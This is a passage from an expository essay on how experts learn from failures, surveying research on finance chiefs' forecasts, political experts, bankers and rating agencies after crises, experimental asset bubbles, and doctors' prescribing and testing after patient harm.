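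The financial crisis does not seem to have made finance chiefs better calibrated for long either. None of the 280 executives who answered in early 2008 gave a range that contained the following year's return. If finance chiefs had learned a lasting lesson, the hit rate should have risen in later years, but it fell from 36.8% in the surveys up to mid-2011 to 24.0% in those from then until 2017. The comparison is imperfect because the people answering changed and the hit rate depends on the market as well as on the width of the ranges.

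### Why strong beliefs change slowly

Boutros and colleagues explain the slow learning with a Bayesian model. Each executive has a belief about the variance of market returns, which is the square of the standard deviation, and holds that belief with a certain strength. The strength can be expressed as the number of years of evidence that seem to stand behind it. If an executive's belief is worth n years, and we treat the expected return as known, the model's updating rule amounts to

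new variance = (n × old variance + squared error) / (n + 1),

where the error is the distance between the actual return and the expected one. A large n protects the old belief, as the 10,000 trials did in the failure-rate example.

An executive with the average range among those who missed gives a range of 12.3 points. Dividing by 2.65, the conversion the researchers use, gives a standard deviation of 4.6 points and a variance of 21.5. If the market lands 17.1 points from her forecast, or one historical standard deviation, the squared error is 292. How far she then widens her range depends on n.

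| Years of evidence behind the belief | Range before the miss | Range after the miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.3 points | 21.6 points |
| 35 | 12.3 points | 14.3 points |
| 100 | 12.3 points | 13.0 points |

The middle row matches the 2.0 points by which the executives widened their ranges. In this illustration, they reacted as if they had based those ranges on 35 years of very calm markets. Markets were not that calm over any long period that Boutros and colleagues checked. The standard deviation of returns was always between 16 and 17 points, and the figures are public.

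In the model, each new return adds to the evidence, so later misses count for less and the order of events matters. Executives who missed and then hit ended up with ranges 2.4 points wider than at the start, while those who hit and then missed ended up with ranges 2.8 points narrower. If the model is right, people learn most from a failure that comes early, before a run of successes has strengthened their beliefs.

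But the model predicts that executives keep learning slowly, whereas they seem to stop altogether. If the executive in the example kept facing errors of the same typical size, her range would reach about 26 points after 14 years. Boutros and colleagues acknowledge that even their longest-serving forecasters do not converge on the right width. They mention the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's suggestion that people adjust from a starting number and stop once they are no longer sure they should go further. They also inferred how strongly the executives held their beliefs from the narrow ranges, without measuring it directly, so the central part of the model remains a plausible guess.

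### How political experts defended their misses

Political experts often build careers on a theory of how the world works, whereas few finance chiefs have any pride at stake in how much the stock market varies. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from political experts, who typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. They divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election, according to how likely each seemed. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book in which Tetlock reported the results, Collins writes that the experts did barely better than someone who gave each outcome the same chance.

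Tetlock also measured whether experts changed their minds as much as they should. He based the standard on their own earlier answers, so they could not object that it was unfair. For example, an expert might be 80% sure of her theory and say that a certain outcome has a 20% chance if the theory is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. If that outcome then occurs, her confidence in the theory should fall to 57% under Bayes' rule.

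The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many small ideas and distrust grand theories, made about 59% of the change this standard required. Hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, made about 19%. In the example, a fox's confidence would fall from 80% to about 67%, and a hedgehog's only to 76%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in their theory after the forecast failed.

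The experts explained away their missed forecasts in several ways. Many said they had been almost right. Some said they had made the right mistake, because it was better to err on the side of caution. Others said that only their timing was off, because the trend they had described was real and would eventually become clear. By the end of the study, experts who had started out confident in their forecasting ability could sound like radical sceptics about whether anyone can forecast politics.

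Any of these defences could be true in a particular case. An outcome with a 20% chance happens one time in five, and an expert who abandoned a good theory after every such surprise would be overreacting. But the experts used the defences selectively. Collins notes that almost nobody excused a rival whose prediction had narrowly failed. When Tetlock changed the scoring to give hedgehogs credit for being almost right or for making the safer mistake, they still did worse than foxes. The defence about timing could hold for only a few hedgehogs, because their theories contradicted one another.

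Many experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. This may be harder to correct than an excuse, since an expert who thinks she was right has nothing to explain. A simple remedy is to write down the forecast with a number and a date.

One of Tetlock's exercises suggests that experts don't forecast better when they imagine more ways to be wrong. He asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, and then asked again with the possibilities divided into many detailed scenarios. The probabilities of the separate scenarios should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and 2.09 among foxes, who found too many of the scenarios plausible. When the foxes then scaled their answers back to a total of 1, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. A failure that makes experts imagine many new dangers could similarly make them more cautious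 without helping them judge which dangers are likely.

### Fast feedback and training

Weather forecasters show that people can give well-calibrated ranges. In experiments from 1972 to 1975, described in *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* (1975), Murphy and Winkler asked forecasters in Denver and Milwaukee for ranges that had a 50% or a 75% chance of containing the next high or low temperature, 12 to 36 hours ahead.

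| Stated chance | Temperatures inside the range, Denver | Temperatures inside the range, Milwaukee |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% | 53.9% |
| 75% | 73.5% | 79.4% |

Only five forecasters produced these ranges, two in Denver and three in Milwaukee, but their results were very different from the finance chiefs'. All five worked in offices that had issued rain probabilities to the public since 1965. Temperature forecasts normally came without probabilities, so the forecasters seem to have applied a skill learned from predicting rain. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) also judged both kinds of forecast favourably, using a wider set of American programmes.

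Quick feedback is the obvious explanation. A weather forecaster can collect hundreds of results in a year, while a finance chief waits a year for each one. Surveying finance chiefs every quarter does not help much, because their one-year forecasts overlap, so 12 years of surveys cover only about 12 separate years of returns. Political forecasts and forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone can take even longer to resolve, and the experts may then dispute the result. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, gave the example of the Soviet Union. Liberals and conservatives had both misjudged it before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and both explained their errors away.

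Scarce feedback cannot fully explain the finance chiefs' problem, however, because ten separate years of results would be enough to reveal it. If an executive's 80% ranges were sound, the chance that three or fewer of the ten would contain the actual return would be less than one in a thousand. But to notice the problem, an executive has to look up each old range, compare it with the return, and remember the earlier misses as well as the latest one. Weather forecasters also had an easier task in some respects, since the next day's temperature is more predictable than the next year's stock market. It may also have helped that Murphy and Winkler had them build each range in steps, first choosing a middle value and then dividing what lay on either side into equally likely parts.

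Training can partly make up for slow feedback. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers in forecasting tournaments to receive training or none. The training took less than an hour and taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened, averaging independent estimates and reviewing past forecasts. Trained forecasters were 6 to 11% more accurate than the others in each of four yearly tournaments, measured by the squared gap between their probabilities and what happened. Practice also improved accuracy, largely independently of the training.

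Each tournament lasted about nine months, far longer than the twelve weeks at which most tests of debiasing games stop. The researchers revised the training every year, and people who returned stayed in the same group, so the results don't show that the effect of an hour of training lasts four years. The forecasters also kept answering questions and could see their scores and rankings throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence of how long the benefit would last in a job without scores. Chang and colleagues regard feedback as necessary for improvement but probably not sufficient without practice. They rank telling people about their biases as the least effective method, which fits the failure of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's three pages of instructions.

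Good judgment lasted in these conditions. Mellers and colleagues (2015) report in *The psychology of intelligence analysis* that differences in skill were surprisingly stable among 743 forecasters who predicted 199 events over two years. In a related analysis of more than 400,000 predictions from four years of tournaments, which Atanasov (2021) introduced on a statistics blog, the more accurate forecasters tended to revise their probabilities often and by small amounts. They were revising forecasts on open questions, not changing their minds after a failure, but the habit requires regular news and a recorded forecast to revise. A finance chief who thinks about the range once a year lacks that practice, and she doesn't have her earlier number unless she wrote it down.

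## Bankers, credit raters and traders after a crisis

A bank has more ways to keep the lesson of a mistake than a finance chief who answers a survey. It has files on its bad loans, people employed to review them, and some of the staff who made those loans. If the files and reviews preserve the lesson of a crisis, a bank that lost heavily should be safer in the next one, even after the staff who made the loans have left. But if only those staff remember the lesson, the bank loses it as they leave, and they may take it to another bank.

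### Banks that lost the most in 1998

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and prices of risky securities fell around the world. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost 44% of its capital in a month, and the Federal Reserve arranged for more than ten banks to rescue it. Citigroup and Chase Manhattan each lost about half their market value. Robert Rubin, then Treasury secretary, called it the worst financial crisis in fifty years. A bigger crisis began nine years later. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) examines whether the banks hurt in the first crisis did better or worse in the second.

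Under the learning hypothesis, a bank that suffers badly in a crisis changes its business or takes less risk, so the banks that lost most in 1998 should have lost less than others in 2007 and 2008. Under the business model hypothesis, a bank keeps making money in the way that made it vulnerable, so the same banks should have suffered both times. If every crisis is unique, a bank's losses in 1998 should be unrelated to its losses in 2007 and 2008.

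American banks whose shares fell more in the 1998 crisis also tended to fall more in the crisis that began in 2007. Across 347 banks, shares fell by an average of 26% between 3 August 1998 and each bank's lowest point that year, and by 31% a year from July 2007 to December 2008. For each extra percentage point a bank had lost in 1998, it lost 0.66 points more a year in the later crisis, so a bank that fell by 36% in 1998 would typically have lost about 38% a year. The link shrank by about a quarter when Fahlenbrach and colleagues controlled for size, leverage (assets relative to the owners' equity) and several other differences, but it was still almost as strong as the link between leverage and losses.

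Twenty-six of the banks, or 7.5%, had failed by the end of 2009. A bank that had done 12.5 points worse than another in 1998 was about five percentage points more likely to fail.

Most of the link between banks' losses in the two crises came from the banks that did worst in 1998. After controlling for other factors, the worst-hit fifth lost about 17 percentage points a year more in the second crisis than the fifth that had done best, while the groups in between did not clearly differ from the best. The link held only for the larger half of the sample, although small banks' shares had fallen just as far in 1998. Many banks also did not follow the pattern. Fifty-one banks were in the bottom third in both crises, compared with about 39 expected by chance.

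Having a chief executive who had been through the 1998 crisis did not, on average, protect a bank in the next one. In the sample, 43% of the banks had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006, and the link between performance in the two crises was much the same at those banks as at the others. Lehman Brothers had the same chief executive in both crises. In March 2008 he said, "We learned a ton in '98," and six months later Lehman went bankrupt. At Goldman Sachs, though, an executive who never wanted to depend on short-term funding again changed the firm's finances by getting permission in 2004 to borrow for longer periods.

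The 51 banks that did badly in both crises grew faster than other banks in the three years before each one, by 45% before the first and 70% before the second. Their leverage was also about 30% higher. Short-term debt, which lenders can refuse to renew in a panic, made up 27% of their liabilities in 1997 and 18% in 2006, against about 9% at other banks in both years. The drop may be a small sign of learning, but in 2006 these banks still relied on such debt about twice as heavily as the rest.

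Fahlenbrach and colleagues concede that the banks might have learned to buy safer assets, which then turned out to be unexpectedly bad. This is possible, since nobody can measure well how risky an asset looked beforehand, but it doesn't explain why the same banks kept growing fast and relying on short-term borrowing. A better defence is that their managers remembered 1998 and decided that the profits of the good years were worth another bad year. Share prices can't be used to tell whether they made that choice or forgot. Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2012), which summarises the published version of the study, leaves open whether the persistent trait is the bank's risk culture, its business model or both.

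### Loan officers who have never seen a bust

A bank's staff may become more or less skilled even if its business model stays the same for decades. In *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior*, Berger and Udell (2002) proposed that lending standards loosen as the officers who handled the last wave of bad loans leave or get out of practice.

Just after a bust, loan officers spend much of their time on borrowers who cannot pay. They learn which kinds of company defaulted, which contract terms limited the loss and which warning signs they missed. In the following years some of them leave or are promoted, and the bank hires replacements who have never seen a loan portfolio go bad. It also hires extra staff to meet rising demand for loans. Suppose 10% of officers leave each year. Ten years after the bust, 35% of the staff would have lived through it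 if the department had stayed the same size, and 21% if it had grown by 5% a year. The veterans may also have lost some skill, because they have had few bad loans to practise on.

In this account, loan officers become more optimistic and also get worse at telling weak borrowers from strong ones, so they approve applicants they would have turned down a few years earlier. This would mean that their judgment had really been corrected and that the correction was later lost.

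Supervision weakens at the same time. A bank's loan review department judges loan officers largely by how their loans turn out. In a boom hardly any loans default, so the reviewers have little evidence to tell a good officer from a lucky one. Regulators and investors know even less. Managers who suspect a problem could charge higher interest on whole classes of loans, but good customers would then pay more too, which might drive them away. Berger and Udell suggest that some banks may knowingly let standards slip and wait until the next bust to separate the good officers from the bad.

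Berger and Udell tested the idea with records of American banks from 1980 to 2000. They dated each bank's last bust to the year when its allowance for loan losses was largest relative to its loans, looking at the current year and the ten before it. They examined whether the bank increased its business lending, accepted smaller interest premiums or reported easier standards as more years passed since the bust. The data included 203,243 yearly observations of loan growth, about 2.3 million individual loans and more than 2,000 survey answers from senior loan officers. Because banks have their busts at different times, Berger and Udell could separate the effect of time since a bust from anything that affected all banks in a given year, such as a recession. They concluded that the results support the hypothesis.

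The evidence supports the timing more than the cause. The main variable counts years since a bust, not officers who left, so the same pattern could appear if every officer stayed and grew more optimistic. Growth in lending is also an indirect sign of loose standards, because a bank may have found more good borrowers. A better test would use personnel records to check whether officers hired after a bust make worse loans than colleagues at the same bank who lived through it.

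Some of the caution that follows a bust is poor judgment. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in 2001 that "the worst loans are made at the top of the business cycle", but he added that at the bottom of the cycle banks refuse even creditworthy customers. Some of the later loosening therefore corrects excessive caution, and a bank that kept its post-bust standards forever would turn away many people who could repay.

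### How long personal losses last

The hypothesis assumes that people who live through a bust remember it at least for a while, and evidence from households suggests that they may remember it for decades. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2009) calculated a weighted average of the stock market returns that each person in a series of American surveys had lived through. The published version, which covers surveys from 1960 to 2007, reports that people who had experienced low returns were less willing to take financial risks, less likely to own stocks and more pessimistic about future returns. Those who did own stocks put a smaller share of their money into them.

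Recent returns had the strongest influence, but returns early in life still mattered several decades later. The effect explains why few young households owned stocks in the early 1980s, after a decade of poor returns, and why many did in the late 1990s, after a decade of good ones. Older people had lived through the same years, but those years made up a smaller part of their experience.

Investors' caution after a loss can last a lifetime, far longer than the nine years for which floods affected insurance, but there is little reason to think it makes their forecasts more accurate. Next year's return does not depend on when an investor was born. A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old can look up the same market history, and if they used all of it, their forecasts would not differ according to which part they had lived through.

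Professionals also seem to carry their experiences from one employer to the next. *CEOs' Prior Professional Experiences and Bank Risk* follows the careers of 658 chief executives of American commercial banks from 1992 to 2022. Those who had earlier worked in a lower position at a distressed bank ran banks with more capital, more liquid assets and less leverage. Recent bad experiences had a stronger influence than old ones, and good experiences had none. Cautious boards may prefer to hire cautious people, so the chief executives may not have caused all of the difference.

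Firms can also stay cautious for a long time. *Does a Bank's History Affect Its Risk-Taking?* (Bouwman and Malmendier, 2015) used reports that American banks filed with regulators from 1984 to 2010. Banks that had survived a period with too little capital tended to hold more equity afterwards, and they had fewer bad loans, smaller write-offs or steadier earnings 10 to 25 years later. Few of the staff from the crisis would still have been there after 25 years. Seeing many other banks fail did not have the same effect.

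These results are hard to reconcile with the experience of banks that suffered in both 1998 and 2007. The severity of the first crisis may partly explain the difference. Bank shares recovered by an average of 18% in the six months after their low in 1998, so a bank could treat the episode as a temporary setback. By contrast, a bank that runs short of capital may have to raise more or close, and once it has rebuilt its capital, it may keep the larger cushion as a matter of policy. Careful banks are also more likely to survive a shortage of capital, so some of the survivors may have been careful all along.

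### Credit ratings after 2008

Credit rating agencies failed very publicly in 2008, when securities they had given their highest grades collapsed. In the following years, they had another reason to relax their standards, because the banks whose securities they rated could switch to another agency.

Commercial mortgage-backed securities are the best example of this. A bank pools loans on offices, shops and hotels, and sells investors slices of the pool. The lowest slice takes the first losses. If the lower slices make up 20% of the pool, owners of the top slice lose nothing until losses exceed 20% of the pool. A rating agency decides how large this cushion must be for a top rating. A smaller cushion lets the bank sell more of the pool as top-rated, at a better price, and the bank can choose the agency that requires the smallest cushion.

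*CMBS Subordination Ratings, Inflation, and the Crisis of 2007-2009* attributes the collapse in this market mainly to shrinking cushions. The underlying loans had changed little between 1996 and 2008, and borrowers defaulted at about the same rate as in the 1970s and 1980s. Competition probably contributed. Cohen and Manuszak (2013), in *Ratings Competition in the CMBS Market*, found that between 2002 and 2007 cushions were thinner when Fitch, the smallest of the three big agencies, had a larger share of the business. Becker and Milbourn, in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew, its older rivals Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default.

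After 2008 the three big rating agencies had poor reputations and little to gain from generous ratings, because there was little business to win. Flynn and Ghent (2018), in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, studied the new agencies that entered the market afterward. The entrants gave higher ratings than the established agencies, especially on slices that pay investors interest but no principal. Flynn and Ghent also found what they call suggestive evidence that the established agencies rated a type of security more generously as the entrants won more of that market. The established agencies' ratings also rose where banks shopped around for a rating.

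A rating agency that stayed strict could lose business. When Moody's asked for larger cushions against losses on the riskiest securities, banks hired agencies with easier requirements, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis-Era Lesson on Lofty Ratings Returns in Property Bonds* (2017). Two smaller firms, DBRS and Kroll, gained business around 2013 and 2014. By late 2014, analysts at Credit Suisse thought that shopping for ratings had become systematic while lending standards loosened further, according to Financial Advisor's *Ratings Shopping Imperiled by Move Against S&P* (2014).

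S&P faced the same pressure after a second, smaller embarrassment. It made a procedural mistake, and issuers shut it out of a large part of the commercial mortgage market. Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, found that S&P then eased its standards relative to other agencies and partly recovered its business as it did so. They could compare the agencies' standards because several agencies usually rate the same security.

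The established agencies may have been too strict after 2008, in which case the entrants' higher ratings could have been more accurate. Settling this would require comparing later losses on securities that different agencies had given the same rating. The loosening did not require anybody to forget the crisis. The people at Moody's who asked for thicker cushions evidently remembered it, and banks took their business elsewhere. Like the companies that stock analysts covered, the banks that paid for ratings had reasons to prefer favourable ones.

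### Repeated crashes in the laboratory

In a laboratory, economists can control staff, incentives and economic conditions, and they know exactly what a share is worth. Duffy (2019), in *Asset Pricing Experiments*, describes the standard design, which dates from 1988. Nine to twelve people receive different mixtures of cash and shares and trade for 15 periods. In a common version, each share pays a dividend at the end of every period of 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents, all equally likely, and is worthless after the last one. The average dividend is 24 cents, so the value of a share in period t is

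24 × (16 − t) cents.

A share is worth 360 cents in the first period, 144 in the tenth and 24 in the last. All the traders are told this, but newcomers still produce bubbles. The price usually starts below the share's value but doesn't fall along with it, so traders end up paying far more than the share is worth. In most groups, the price then crashes in the last period or two.

A crash can correct two mistakes. Some traders don't understand what a share is worth. *Double Bubbles In Assets Markets With Multiple Generations* (Deck, Porter and Smith, 2014) reviews an experiment in which buyers could not resell their shares and still paid more than the dividends could return, so they cannot have been hoping to resell at a higher price. Other traders understand the value but expect somebody to pay more later. Once a group has been through a crash together, each member has reason to doubt that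 the others will pay more. In the group's second market the price tends to collapse sooner, and by the third there is usually little bubble left.

Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008), in *Thar She Blows*, ran 28 sessions to test whether this learning would survive a change in conditions. They mixed experienced traders into new groups, so nobody could be sure what the others had learned. They made dividends larger on average and less predictable, with a top payment of 98 cents instead of 60. They also doubled the traders' cash and halved their shares, which quadrupled the money per share. Bubbles came back, but when groups repeated the market under these harder conditions, bubbles were rare by the third session. The traders' learning lasted as long as the market stayed roughly the same.

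In *Are You Experienced?*, Shachat and Wang (2014) repeated the exercise with students at Xiamen University in China. Eighteen groups of nine traded in three identical markets, either all on one day or a week apart. Some of the better earners then joined new groups for a fourth market, with changes like those Hussam and colleagues made. The table gives the average gap between price and value, in either direction, as a percentage of the average value.

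| Market | All on one day | A week apart |
|---|---|---|
| First | 52% | 54% |
| Second | 39% | 32% |
| Third | 31% | 22% |
| Fourth, changed conditions | 74% | 48% |

By the third market the traders had mostly stopped overpaying, but they still paid too little in the early periods, as they had from the start. In the fourth market all six new groups produced bubbles. Traders who had learned over several weeks made smaller errors than those who had learned in a single day. This fits much other research on memory, but there were only three groups of each kind. No beginners traded under the changed conditions, so the experiment cannot show how much the earlier experience still helped.

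The fourth market was about four weeks after the traders' first session, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023), in *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, give memory a larger role. They trained simulated traders by trial and reward, and found that those who had experienced a bubble bought based on value and dampened later bubbles, while those who hadn't bought because prices were rising. They suggest that real markets stay calm after a crash until the memory fades. Judging by the laboratory results, a change in conditions, such as credit becoming cheap or a new technology making profits hard to predict, can bring bubbles back before then.

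Not every experiment finds that experience reduces bubbles. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2020), in *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*, repeated each market three times and saw sizable bubbles throughout. But a large 2024 replication by Huber and colleagues found much less mispricing in a second market than in the first, according to FORRT's *Thar She Blows*, an entry in a database of replications. Experience probably shrinks bubbles in the standard design, but how much seems to depend on details of the market.

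Staff turnover is easier to isolate in experimental markets than in a bank, because the experimenter decides who joins. Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore (2005), in *Bubbles and Experience*, mixed experienced traders with beginners and found much smaller bubbles even when the experienced traders were a minority. Xie and Zhang (2016), in *Bubbles and experience*, replaced either a third or two thirds of the traders with newcomers in each of four consecutive markets. Bubbles still shrank from one market to the next, but more slowly. If this carries over to banks, a loan department might keep its standards with a fairly small core of veterans, provided they have as much influence on each loan as an experienced trader has on a price. The bank would lose that protection if it moved its veterans to head office and left the lending to recruits.

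Newcomers also bring money. Deck and colleagues ran a market of 25 periods in which new traders arrived with cash and older ones left with theirs. Prices rose above value when a generation entered and fell when one left, producing two bubbles in the life of a single share. This happened even though the traders had passed a test on calculating the share's value and a screen reminded them of it every period.

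Changing a market's rules can have much of the same effect on bubbles as experience does. In earlier experiments that Deck and colleagues describe, bubbles almost disappeared among complete beginners when shares paid a single dividend at the end instead of one in each period. The traders then had no new cash coming in to bid prices up, and they had to think about what the share would finally pay. Letting traders buy and sell the next periods' shares in advance had a similar effect.

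## Doctors after a patient is harmed

Hospitals and insurers record which doctor treated each patient, what she ordered and when, so researchers can compare thousands of doctors' decisions just before and just after a bad outcome. The resulting estimates of how long doctors change their behavior are more precise than those for bankers or analysts, but they range from about three days to at least a year.

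### Extra tests after a blood clot

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in the lungs. It can kill, but its main symptom, shortness of breath, usually has another cause. Doctors check for a clot with a blood test or a CT scan. *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) examined 416,720 visits for shortness of breath to 7,370 emergency doctors at US veterans' hospitals. The doctors tested 9.0% of these patients. In the ten days after diagnosing a clot, doctors tested their other patients 1.4 percentage points more often than in the ten days before. Ly found no significant change in any of the five ten-day intervals that followed.

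The extra testing may have lasted longer than ten days. Doctors' testing rate was 0.87 points higher in the 60 days after the diagnosis than in the 60 days before. If all the extra testing had come in the first ten days, the average increase over the 60 days would have been only about 0.2 points. The margins of error for the later intervals also include a rise of 1.4 points.

On the other hand, the design may exaggerate the rise, because the period before the diagnosis by definition excludes other patients with a diagnosed clot and the period after it does not. Such patients make up 1.2% of visits, and doctors presumably tested nearly all of them, so excluding them could lower the earlier testing rate by about a percentage point. Ly acknowledges that this distorts the share of tests that find a clot, but it could affect the testing rate too.

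Some other explanations are less likely. The patients looked much the same before and after, and doctors did not order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays. Patients cannot sue these doctors for malpractice, so fear of a lawsuit probably played little part. Ly considers the results consistent with the availability heuristic, since a recent clot is easy to recall. New evidence could hardly explain a return to normal after ten days, because the average doctor in the sample saw about 23 patients a year with shortness of breath, which is fewer than one every ten days.

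It is also unclear whether the extra tests were a mistake. Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2025), in *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes*, describe a doctor by her diagnostic skill, γ, and her threshold, τ, which is how worrying the signs must be before she acts. In their model, the signs average +1 in patients who need the test and −1 in those who don't, with random noise that shrinks as skill rises. If F is the normal cumulative distribution, the doctor tests

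- F(γ(1 − τ)) of the patients who need it, and
- F(γ(−1 − τ)) of the patients who don't.

The table applies these formulas to three invented doctors.

| Doctor | Tests among patients with a clot | Tests among patients without one |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scare (γ = 1, τ = 0.5) | 69% | 7% |
| More cautious (γ = 1, τ = 0) | 84% | 16% |
| More skilled (γ = 1.5, τ = 0.5) | 77% | 1% |

Among 1,000 patients, 12 of them with a clot, the more cautious doctor would find about two more clots than before and order about 90 more tests on patients without one. The extra testing might be worthwhile if she had been testing too little, but she is no better at telling which patients have a clot. Ly could not determine whether the real doctors had been testing too little or began to test too much.

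### Colonoscopies and deliveries

A colonoscopy can detect bowel cancer early, but it occasionally causes bleeding or tears the bowel. *Assessing the impact of colonoscopy complications on use of colonoscopy* (Keating, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) followed 30,704 American doctors, most of them in primary care, and their patients aged 65 and over. Of these doctors, 4,864 had at least one patient who went to hospital or died because of such a complication. Colonoscopies among a doctor's patients fell by 2.1% in the second quarter after the complication, then returned to the expected rate. The changes in the first and third quarters were smaller and not statistically significant. Patients often wait months for a colonoscopy, so the delayed drop probably means that doctors became more reluctant to refer people soon after the complication.

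The drop was tiny, about one fewer colonoscopy for every 19 doctors in that quarter. It came from doctors under about 50, whose patients had 5.1% fewer colonoscopies in the second quarter and 2.4% fewer in the third. The number for older doctors' patients did not measurably change. Keating and colleagues suggest less experienced doctors may be more prone to bias after a rare event. But a doctor with fewer past cases has more to learn from each new one, so some of the difference may be reasonable.

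The doctors seem to have cut back on colonoscopies for younger and older patients alike. If they had learned to weigh the risks better, they might have cut back mainly for patients over 75, for whom guidelines advise against routine screening. Keating and colleagues think the doctors returned to their normal behavior after later experience without complications. However, the average doctor's patients had only 2.5 colonoscopies a quarter, and a few procedures without complications are little evidence about the risk of a rare one.

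Obstetricians return to normal much faster. Manasvini Singh, a health economist, studied more than 86,000 deliveries over 21 years at two hospitals and described the results in *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions* (The Conversation). After complications in a vaginal delivery, a doctor was up to 3.6% more likely to deliver the next baby by caesarean. After complications in a caesarean, the doctor was up to 3.4% more likely to deliver the next baby vaginally. Singh estimates that these switches lead to about 23 potentially inappropriate caesareans and 50 potentially inappropriate vaginal deliveries a year at each hospital.

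Only the most recent delivery affected the doctor's choice. *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room* (Li and Colby, 2021), a commentary on Singh's study, reports that the effect was slightly larger when the two deliveries were less than 20 hours apart and disappeared when they were more than 72 hours apart. Two women who happen to give birth one after the other have little in common medically, so the first woman's complications are a poor guide to treating the second. Mothers and babies did slightly worse after doctors switched delivery methods in this way.

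The more experienced obstetricians switched more often. Li and Colby add that doctors who relied more on this rule had worse results over time. *What Passed Is Past?*, an earlier conference version of Singh's work, reports, however, that frequent switching was associated with significant improvement among the worst-performing doctors. A doctor whose usual choices are poor may have more to gain from trying the alternative, but the correlation does not establish that switching caused the improvement.

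Obstetricians may remember a frightening case for longer when it involves an optional risk. Many women who have had a caesarean can attempt a vaginal birth the next time, with a small risk that the uterus will rupture. In Patient Safety Solutions' *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in the Delivery Room* (2021), the columnist recalls that hospitals' rates of these births rose for a time, then fell sharply after an obstetrician had a patient with a ruptured uterus, or only heard of one. This is one practitioner's recollection. Keating and colleagues, by contrast, found that after a colonoscopy complication, other doctors in the same practice did not refer fewer patients.

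### A year of withheld warfarin

The longest-lasting change in doctors' behavior after a medical complication involves warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, allows clots to form in the heart and travel to the brain, where they cause strokes. Warfarin reduces this risk but can cause dangerous bleeding. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) used health records from Ontario to examine how doctors responded to strokes and to bleeding.

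The study covered 530 doctors who had a patient on warfarin admitted to hospital with a serious bleed and who treated other patients with atrial fibrillation in the 90 days before and after. For each doctor, it compared the last of these other patients treated before the bleed with the first treated after it, then repeated the comparison for patients treated later in the year. It did the same for doctors with a patient who had a stroke while not taking warfarin. The table gives the odds that a patient received warfarin after the event, relative to the odds before it. A figure below 1 means doctors prescribed it less.

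| Days after the event | After a bleed on warfarin | After a stroke without warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 91–180 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| 181–270 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| 271–360 | 0.72 | 1.23 |

Before the bleed, about 48% of the doctors' patients received warfarin. An odds ratio of 0.60 implies that about 36% did three to six months later. By the study's last quarter, the figure had recovered only to about 40%, so the effect probably took more than a year to fade. The effect may have been smaller in the first quarter because some doctors had not yet heard about the bleed. The doctors prescribed ACE inhibitors, another type of heart drug, as often as before, so they had not become warier of prescribing in general.

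The doctors probably drew the wrong lesson. The main problem was that they already prescribed warfarin too little, with only 30 to 60% of suitable patients getting it. Under the guidelines of the time, about 92% of the patients in the comparison were at high risk of stroke, both in the group seen before the bleed and in the group seen after. One patient's bleed did not make the drug more dangerous for the next patient. A doctor might have learned from it to recognise people who are likely to bleed, and Choudhry and colleagues did not test whether doctors withheld warfarin mainly from them. But with so many patients at high risk of stroke, a cut in prescribing this large must have left some without a drug they needed.

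Doctors who saw a stroke in an untreated patient had a better reason to change, because they may have been prescribing too little, but none of the changes in their prescribing was statistically significant. The study could reliably detect only increases of about 30% or more in the odds of prescribing, so these doctors may have responded a little, especially in the second half of the year. They still differed clearly from the doctors who saw a bleed, since the two groups' margins of error do not overlap in the second and third quarters.

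### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Choudhry and colleagues explain the contrast with what the physician Alvan Feinstein called the "chagrin factor", doctors' tendency to avoid the choices they would regret most. When a patient bleeds on warfarin, the doctor's prescription contributed to the harm, but when an untreated patient has a stroke, the doctor can blame the heart condition. The principle "do no harm" may also make doctors feel worse about injuries they cause than about illnesses they fail to prevent.

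Doctors can also see when a patient on warfarin bleeds, but not when the drug prevents a stroke. In an invented example, ten of 200 patients would have a stroke without warfarin. With it, four have a stroke and three bleed seriously. The drug prevents six strokes and causes three bleeds, but the doctor who prescribes it sees only the three bleeds and the four strokes that happened anyway. However carefully she remembers her cases, warfarin will look worse to her than it is unless she compares her results with those of untreated patients.

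However, doctors do sometimes respond to harm from inaction. Singh points to other research in which doctors who had missed an important diagnosis ordered more tests for later patients. A missed diagnosis is a failure to act, but the doctor can easily see it as her own mistake. Her response may depend on whether she feels responsible for the harm, and people usually feel more responsible for what they did than for what they failed to do.

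How a doctor becomes more cautious after a patient is harmed depends on which option seems safe. After a bleed, she can protect herself by prescribing less, and after a missed diagnosis, by testing more. An extra blood test seldom injures anyone, so too much testing mostly wastes time and money, whereas withholding warfarin can lead to a stroke.

### Lawsuits and defensive medicine

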